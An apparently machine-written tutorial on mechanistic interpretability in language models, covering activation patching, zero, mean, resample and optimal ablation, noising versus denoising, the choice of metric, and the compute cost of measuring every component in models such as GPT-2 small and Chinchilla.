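# Estimating how much each component of a large model matters: ablation, activation patching and sampling

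## Components, activations and the effect of replacing one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. In a large language model, the behaviour of these parts comes from training rather than design by hand, so researchers have to discover it afterwards. A basic task is localisation, which means finding the parts responsible for a given behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

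A probe, a small classifier trained to read information off a layer of the network, can find information that the network does not use, so inspecting a component is not enough to show that it matters. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) gave this reason for going beyond probes to interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. An intervention changes what one component computes and lets the rest of the network run from there. If the output changes, the component mattered. In activation patching, the main intervention in this subject, the new value is the one the same component has on a different input.

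### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

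Between input and output the model keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state h of position i after layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer the model decodes the state at the final position into logits.

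Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. At every position, a head computes three vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which another matrix maps back into the residual stream. The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix.

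A forward pass, or run, is one computation through the whole model, from tokens to logits. An activation is the value a part of the model computes on a given input. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the output and applies the chain rule backward through the layers, which gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation. Developers use backward passes to train models. They are also useful here because a derivative predicts how the number would respond to a small change in an activation, though replacing an activation is often not a small change.

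### The list of components

Researchers choose what counts as a component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, and the number of nodes can be small or enormous depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. A component can be a whole layer, a single attention head, or only that head's query. The paper's experiments use two fine-grained lists, one of the query, key, value and output of every attention head, and the other of every MLP neuron. Both lists count the same head or neuron at two token positions as two components.

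Treating each position separately is also optional. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced each head's output at all positions together when they studied GPT-2 small. This keeps the list at 144 entries but does not show where in the sentence a head's output matters.

Neurons are convenient because the architecture supplies them, but growing evidence suggests that they are not the most meaningful units. Researchers can instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and can serve as a component. Dictionaries usually have more features than the layer has neurons, but few are active at a time. Kramár and colleagues cite successful dictionaries with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer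 of 500 neurons.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with coarse components, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to finer ones. Path patching, the finest-grained method they describe, changes only what one component passes to one other component.

### Prompt pairs and the metric

Activation patching needs two inputs. The clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt matches it except in the detail under study. Kramár and colleagues use this clean prompt, among others:

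"When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to"

The natural next word is "Jessica". In the corrupted version, "Ashley" replaces the second "Michael", so nothing singles out "Jessica" any more. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up one to one.

Much of the model's computation is the same for both sentences, such as detecting that the text is in English and predicting that a name comes next. Components that do only this work have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes little. Patching therefore finds the components that handle the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda classify corruptions by what they reveal, and changing "Michael" to "Ashley" reveals where the model tracks whether a name occurs twice. Replacing the second "Michael" with "Jessica" would instead make "Michael"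 the right answer, so patching would reveal where the model tracks which name is the answer. Similarly, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows where the model handles the language.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping those tokens for others. The choice matters because an effect is always measured relative to a particular comparison. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the faint peak from swapping the subject for another one.

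The metric turns the output into a single number, such as the probability of the right answer, its negative log probability (which Kramár and colleagues use), or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add vectors to the residual stream and, apart from a normalisation step, the logit difference is a linear function of that stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Metrics with a threshold, such as whether the top answer is correct, are even less useful for exploration because they don't change until replacing a component pushes the output across the threshold.

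### The exact effect

For a component n, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the exact effect is

I(n; x, x′) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Here L is the metric and n(x′) is the activation of n on the corrupted prompt. Measuring it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the activation of n with the saved one, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the metric.

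The first two runs serve for every component, but each component needs a third run of its own.

Suppose the metric is the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael", and A, B and C are attention heads, each at a single token position. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Jessica" | Logit of "Michael" | Metric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | |
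| Corrupted prompt | 13.5 | 14.0 | −0.5 | |
| Clean prompt, A from corrupted | 14.2 | 13.0 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Clean prompt, B from corrupted | 15.0 | 12.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Clean prompt, C from corrupted | 15.2 | 11.8 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Corrupted prompt, A from clean | 14.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | +1.2 |

The effect of A is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8. Replacing A's activation cuts the odds in favour of "Jessica" over "Michael" from about 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Replacing B has almost no effect. C has a positive effect, which means that on the clean prompt it was pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Researchers have found such negative heads in real models. If the metric were a loss such as negative log probability, the signs would be reversed. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of the effect, which gives the order A, C, B.

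Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so every activation before the second "Michael" is identical in the two runs. The effect of replacing any of them is therefore zero and doesn't need to be measured.

One pair of sentences says little about a behaviour in general, so the quantity of interest is usually an average over many pairs:

I(n) = average of I(n; x, x′) over the pairs (x, x′)

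If a second pair gave −0.6 for head A, then I(A) over the two pairs would be −1.2. With D pairs, exact measurement takes D patched runs per component. Averaging can also make a component look unimportant when it has a real effect on only one clean prompt. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components, which may, for example, respond to a particular name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the effect on a single pair as a random variable, since it depends on which pair the researcher draws. On this view, I(n) depends on the metric and the population of prompts as well as the component.

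### Necessity and sufficiency

I(n) measures the effect of putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the last row of the table, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Both are in current use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising by default and also offers denoising and zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero.

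Noising and denoising the same component can change the metric by different amounts. In the example, noising A lowers the metric by 1.8, but denoising it raises the metric by only 1.2. Going from the clean prompt to the corrupted one lowers the metric by 3.5. Corrupting everything except A lowers it by 2.3, to 0.7. The separate drops from corrupting A and corrupting the rest add up to 4.1, which is 0.6 more than the drop from corrupting both. This discrepancy is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. In a linear model the interaction would be zero, and noising and denoising would change the metric by equal amounts in opposite directions.

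Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit, in which a component C depends on A and B, to show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone does nothing because B still works, and denoising either one restores the behaviour. Real models contain backup components like this, so noising can make the main component look less important than it is.

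Denoising can show that a late component is sufficient without picking out the earlier components it depends on. In their hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of the clean computation before it.

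Denoising can also mislead when the metric is the logit difference. In the table's corrupted run, the logit for "Michael" is higher by 0.5. A patch that damaged the model so that it could no longer tell the names apart would raise the metric to 0, which would look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits.

### Where the method comes from

The definition of I(n) comes from causal mediation analysis, which medical statisticians and others use to separate the direct effect of a treatment from effects that pass through an intermediate variable. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate the two without special assumptions. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the example of a drug that causes headaches,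 so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The natural indirect effect of the drug is the change that would follow if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on it. This is a thought experiment, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated under the same conditions. In a neural network, the prompt corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin, and a researcher can run the model under both conditions and combine them.

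Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the idea to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", for example, the model is 0.14 times as likely to continue with "he" as with "she"; after "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They ran the model on sentences like the first, set individual neurons to the values they would have had on sentences like the second, and measured how much the ratio changed. They did the same for attention heads with other sentence pairs. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. If effects are concentrated like this, most measurements in a sweep of every component are of components that have little effect.

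In the same year, Geiger and colleagues introduced the name interchange intervention for the same operation. They used it for a different purpose, to test whether a vector inside a model plays the role of a particular variable in a known algorithm. They ran about 7 million interventions, one for every pair of examples in their dataset, but this was feasible at only one of the 36 locations they were considering. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gave the operation a general definition, in which some variables of a "base" run take the values they would have on one or more "source" inputs.

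Meng and colleagues introduced the name causal tracing for a form of denoising in which they added noise to the subject of a factual sentence and then restored clean states one at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Others have since used the name for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest avoiding the term.

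All of these studies reran the model for each intervention, which is manageable for 144 heads. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the amount of computation as a major challenge for the method, because a full sweep needs a forward pass for every component. For single neurons at single positions in a large model, that can mean billions of passes, most of which would only confirm that a component has almost no effect. Researchers therefore need a way to learn the effects, or at least find the large ones, without measuring them all.

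## Zero, mean, resampled and patched activations

The exact effect I(n) compares a normal run with one in which component n has a different activation. So far that activation has mostly come from a matched prompt. Researchers use several other replacements, and the same component can have a large effect under one and almost none under another. Because the replacement determines which effect is being estimated, researchers have to choose it before they try to estimate effects with little compute.

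### The replacement values

In the table, x is the prompt and n(x) is the activation that the component would normally have on it.

| Replacement | New value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | the average of n(z) over a reference set of prompts z | What happens if later layers get the component's typical activation, whatever the prompt? |
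| Resample ablation | n(z) for a random prompt z, independent of x | What happens if the activation keeps its usual spread of values but has nothing to do with the prompt? |
| Added noise | n(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean zero | How much does the output depend on the exact activation? |
| Activation patching | n(x′) for a matched prompt x′ | Does the component carry the detail that differs between x and x′? |
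| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that harms the model least on average | How well could the model do without any information from the component? |

The reference set for a mean can be general text, the prompts of one task, or corrupted versions of those prompts. The mean can be taken over all token positions together or separately for each position. A mean over one task keeps the information its prompts share, such as that a name comes next, while a mean over general text mostly loses it.

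When researchers add noise to the key tokens instead of the component, they use the noisy run as the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors in the dataset.

The names vary too. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for patching from a corrupted prompt, whereas Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use it only for patching from a random prompt. Li and Janson also distinguish total ablation, where the new value is independent of x, from partial ablation, where it still depends on x. Noise and patching are partial ablations. A matched prompt shares most of its words with x, so the patched activation still holds a good deal of information about x.

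### A neuron that is always near 5

In a made-up example, a neuron's activation lies between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt, and later layers add 0.4 times that activation to the logit difference. On one prompt, the activation is 5.1 and the logit difference is 3.00.

| Replacement | Activation | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 3.00 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0.96 | −2.04 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 2.96 | −0.04 |
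| Resample | 4.9 | 2.92 | −0.08 |

This neuron looks vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation, and both figures are correct. The model depends on the neuron's value being about 5, much as it depends on the constants built into its layers, but that value carries almost no information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, writes an activation as a reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

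The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods caused in several language models. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 to 0.999. Mean activations in these models are close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. In GPT-2, which is used in much of the research on ablation, means are often well away from zero, and the correlation was only 0.541.

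### Error in the mean

Researchers don't know the true mean over all the prompts of interest, so they average over a sample. If an activation has standard deviation σ, the average of k independent values typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√k. For the invented neuron, with σ of at most 0.1, a sample of 96 gives an error of at most about 0.01, or 0.004 in the metric. For a component with σ = 2 and the same influence on the metric, the same sample size would give an error of about 0.2, or 0.08 in the metric, twice the mean-ablation effect in the table. A sample of 20,000 would reduce the error in the metric to below 0.006.

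*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads, estimates mean activations from 96 prompts, pooling all token positions. Li and Janson use 20,000 samples and compute a separate mean for each position.

The same error enters every ablated run, so testing on more prompts does not average it out. Resample ablation is noisier on any one prompt, but its noise does average out if each prompt gets a fresh draw. If the metric is a nonlinear function of the activation, there is also a bias of about half the curvature times σ²/k.

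A large sample of prompts can still give a poor estimate of the mean activation at some positions. The prompts in Li and Janson's experiment varied in length, so few reached the late positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would have been that prompt's own activation, which is the information that ablation should remove. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

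### Does ablation remove a component's contribution?

Researchers commonly read an ablation effect as the amount a component contributes. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A component influences the output only through the activation it passes to later parts of the model.
2. The replacement value does not depend on the prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt.
3. The researcher changes nothing else, and the later layers compute as usual.
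4. Therefore, the change in the metric is what the component was contributing.

The conclusion does not follow, even though premises 1 and 3 are true by construction and premise 2 holds for every total ablation. The later layers lose the old value but also receive a new one, and the change in the metric includes the new value's effect on them. If that value never occurred during training, the later layers may not respond to it sensibly.

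Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which presents a method for testing hypotheses about how a network works, recommends resampling activations instead of setting them to zero or their mean. It argues that researchers usually ablate a component to test whether its activations carry no information relevant to the task, even if the model depends on their having roughly their usual values. They cannot be testing the stronger claim that later layers make no use of the activations at all, because they could then replace the activations with enormous numbers, which would break almost any model. Zero and mean ablation change the usual values, so they test a slightly different model. For example, a neuron that always outputs either +3 or −3 has a mean of 0, which it never outputs. Resampling preserves the component's usual distribution and breaks only its link with the prompt.

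Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) make the same objection in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal". They note that setting weights or activations to zero systematically shifts activations off their normal distribution. They still use zero ablation, but change the goal to predicting how the output responds to this shift. That position is consistent, but it gives up step 4, because the response of a shifted model need not equal a contribution in the normal one.

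The objection also applies, less obviously, to resampling and patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. If the first neuron's value comes from the rightmost point of the disc and the second's from the topmost point, each value is normal, but the combined point is √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape. Li and Janson add that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so almost any replacement creates a combination that never occurred in training.

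All of these replacements are off-distribution, so that alone cannot disqualify one. A replacement should be judged by how later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. For example, if the replacement changes an activation h by v, and the next layer's weight matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the next layer's computation is unchanged. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on normal inputs, because the model can then give the expected answer by a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

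Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases by restricting later neurons to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer. If a patch's effect disappears under this restriction, the effect depended on abnormal activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, but that test used a training process to search for a way to flip the answer while avoiding the directions known to carry it, which ordinary patching does not do. These results are fairly reassuring about patching, although the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

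Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in these models, so they knew which interventions used them. The distance between a patched activation and the nearest normal one was a poor guide to whether an intervention used a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, interventions that did so tended to produce activations closer to normal than genuine interventions did. Choosing a realistic-looking replacement is therefore not enough to rule out an effect that works through a hidden pathway.

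### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or as incoherent.

Spoofing can happen even when the new value is normal. Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. Resampling would therefore exaggerate the loss due to the missing information alone.

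Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion by choosing the least harmful constant:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average over x of loss(output with n set to a, normal output)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. No total ablation can do less damage on average than a*, because every total ablation amounts to picking a constant, perhaps at random, without looking at the prompt. Each constant does at least as much damage on average as a*, so a random choice among constants does too. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of a* must be spoofing, since a* contains no more information about the prompt than any other total ablation does.

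They compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model chooses between two names, as in the "Michael and Jessica" prompt.

| Replacement | Mean damage (KL) | Rank correlation with patching | Damage from a* as a share of this damage, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
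| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Patching from a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Resampling, Redwood Research's choice, did almost as much damage as zero ablation, partly because the prompts came from several sentence templates, so a random prompt had different words at nearly every position. The high correlation between optimal ablation and patching is encouraging, but nobody knows the true ranking to check either method against.

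One drawback of optimal ablation is that finding a* requires gradient descent for each component, which Li and Janson start from the mean. The component may never output a*, so the off-distribution objection applies here too. Li and Janson acknowledge that the search could bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many such idle mechanisms. If a component normally sends a strong, specific signal, there may also be no constant that is neutral for later layers.

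### The case for zero and mean ablation

Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges while using it for its main experiments. *Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the group in that sense. Zero ablation is also the right test for someone who wants to delete the neuron that is always near 5, because they need to know that the metric will fall by 2.04. If they can add the missing 5 to a constant in the next layer, the mean-ablation figure of 0.04 is the relevant one.

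Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, can make a network treat zero as neutral, because its later layers learn to cope with missing values. But Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes behaviours harder to localise.

In mean ablation, the mean is the optimal constant if later layers respond linearly to the activation and the loss is squared distance. Real models are not linear, but the mean may be a decent approximation where they are close to linear. Using a constant also avoids inserting details from another prompt, and it doesn't require a matched prompt, which may not exist. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so patching from the second prompt into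 the first would put the activation for "a" where the first prompt has "city".

When a good matched prompt exists, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because ablation also disrupts computation unrelated to the behaviour. Because patching has a narrower focus, a component can be important to the answer and still have a small patching effect.

### How much the choice changes the results

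Different replacement activations often lead to similar conclusions when researchers remove a few important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapped activations, although the size of the effects differed.

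Agreement between the methods is weaker further down the ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried to find backup heads in GPT-2 small from the effect of ablating each head on its own. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

Ablation methods differ most when they replace almost all of a model's components. Researchers often do this to check a circuit, keeping its components and ablating all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when used to remove the important components. When only those components were kept, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. Zero ablation looks better here for a reason unrelated to the circuit, since it also deletes the components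 that make the answer less likely.

The choice of replacement activation can affect which low-compute estimates work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based methods predict the effects of patching well but those of zero ablation much less well.

### Noise or different words

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped tokens on four more tasks besides factual recall, using denoising throughout.

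| Task | Model | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, 145 prompt pairs | GPT-2 XL | MLP layers, five at a time | Noise gives a peak two to five times as high |
| Indirect object identification, 500 prompts | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | The methods detect different heads |
| Completing a year with a later one, 300 prompts | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | Mostly different heads; noise results scattered |
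| Completing Python documentation, 200 prompts | Small four-layer model | Attention heads by position | Noise results scattered, but both methods detect the same two main heads |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Single MLP layers | Swapping gives a peak up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction; little difference for multiplication |

The difference between adding noise and swapping tokens changes direction with the task, so noise does not simply exaggerate effects. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they found some evidence for this in indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they behave the same way, with the names' roles reversed. After noise they put 0.26 on the right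 name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable replacements exist.

The choice of which token to corrupt also matters, because each choice reveals a different part of the same circuit. With the repeated name corrupted, no method found more than one of the three known name movers. With the first two names corrupted instead, five of the six combinations of corruption method and metric found all three, but none found the earlier heads that steer them.

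In the factual recall experiments, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at once gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. A peak from a window of layers therefore should not be credited to the middle layer.

### The choice of metric

Changing the metric can alter the results as much as changing the replacement. In factual recall with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing only the metric reversed which position seemed more important.

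Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. In the name task, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after a swap, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, here a fall of at least 0.027. One of the two known negative heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not detected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability, though both were still detected using the logit difference.

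Dividing by a small probability creates the opposite problem. For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny after a swap, so dividing by it magnified the differences between layers into an extremely sharp peak.

Log probability avoids the floor at zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it barely rises once the right answer is the model's top guess, even if the model's confidence is still growing. It also cannot distinguish a component that makes both names more likely from one that makes only the right name more likely. KL divergence compares the whole output and treats any deviation as damage, so helpful and harmful components cannot cancel out, but it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing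 several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with the run itself. Trying a different replacement value takes much more compute because it requires a new run for every component.

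## The cost of measuring every component

Enumeration means measuring the exact effect of every component, one at a time. For a single prompt pair, it takes a clean run, a corrupted run and one patched run for each of the N components. For D pairs, the total is

runs = D × (N + 2)

Patching each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,600 runs, made up of 14,400 patched runs and two extra runs for each pair. The extra runs add little when there are many components, so the total is close to N × D, where N is the number of components and D is the number of prompt pairs. Studies often use a few hundred prompt pairs, but N ranges from a dozen to billions, depending on what the researcher counts as a component.

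### How many components there are

The table below counts components in two models. The small one has 117 million parameters and, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, the same as GPT-2 small. The large one is Chinchilla, a DeepMind model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer has 64 heads and 32,768 MLP neurons, four times the residual stream's width of 8,192.

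| What counts as a component | Small model | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 80 |
| Attention head | 144 | 5,120 |
| Neuron | 36,864 | 2.6 million |
| Neuron at each position, 15 tokens | 552,960 | 39 million |
| Neuron at each position, 1,024 tokens | 38 million | 2.7 billion |
| Sparse feature, if there are 8 per neuron | 294,912 | 21 million |
| Active sparse feature at each position, 1,024 tokens | 0.8–1.5 million | 54–107 million |
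| Connection between heads and MLPs | 32,491 | 40 million |
| Pair of heads | 10,296 | 13 million |
| Pair of neurons, each at one of 1,024 positions | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Subset of heads | 2 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁵⁴¹ |

The "Michael and Jessica" prompt is 15 tokens long, including the marker that begins the text. The row for active features is based on an assumed 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons, as in the dictionaries that Kramár and colleagues cite.

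The residual stream carries each component's output to every later layer, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads and MLPs. The count in the table treats each MLP as one component and gives every head separate inputs for its query, key and value. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) uses a similar division and counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection and prompt to measure them all, one clean and one patched. Saving the clean run and reusing it would remove nearly half of these runs. Because of the computation required, they measured every connection exactly only for GPT-2 small on the name task.

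Measuring pairs can reveal backup components, but N components form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Shapley values average a component's effect over subsets of the others, so computing them directly would require measuring all 2^N subsets of components.

### A full sweep of Chinchilla

The largest single-component count in the table is the one Kramár and colleagues use to show why enumeration is impractical. The architecture reproduces their figure:

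80 layers × 32,768 neurons × 1,024 positions = 2,684,354,560

The compute needed for such a sweep can be roughly estimated, though the estimate is not a published result. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a run takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens in total. These rates agree with *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which gives 3.19 × 10²⁴ operations for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4.26 trillion tokens and then running it on another 10 trillion.

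For Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rates give:

- One run: 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations
- One sweep: 1.4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.7 billion = 3.8 × 10²³ operations
- Training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Measuring every neuron at every position on a single prompt pair would therefore take about 65% as much compute as training the model, and measuring a second pair would bring the total above the training compute. The sweep processes about 2.7 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as training did, but uses a third as much compute per token. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison.

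The compute needed for this kind of sweep grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more positions to patch and each run takes more operations. On a 15-token prompt, the sweep would take 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about one seven-thousandth of the compute used for training.

### Ways to reduce the cost

A patched run repeats much of the clean run. Replacing an activation in layer 40 changes nothing in the first 39 layers, and replacing one at position 500 changes nothing at the first 499 positions. A researcher who has saved the clean run can start at the patched layer and position, using the saved keys and values wherever later tokens attend to earlier ones. If the components are spread evenly across layers and positions, an average run recomputes about half the layers and half the positions, or a quarter of the work. This would reduce the Chinchilla sweep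 to about 10²³ operations, still about 16% of the number used to train the model.

The saving can be much larger when the two prompts differ only near the end. In the "Michael and Jessica" prompt, the second "Michael" is the eleventh of 15 tokens, so only the last five positions can have nonzero effects. Patching these positions in order means recomputing five, four, three, two and one positions, a total of 15 position computations per neuron instead of 15 × 15 = 225. Halving the layers as well reduces the work by a factor of 30.

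Batching reduces the time the measurements take but not the number of operations. A GPU can process many copies of the prompt together, each with a different component replaced, and read the model's weights from memory only once for the whole batch. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report that 5,664 exact measurements in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took 21.84 seconds, or about 260 per second. At that rate, measuring all 14,336 neurons in the layer would take just under a minute.

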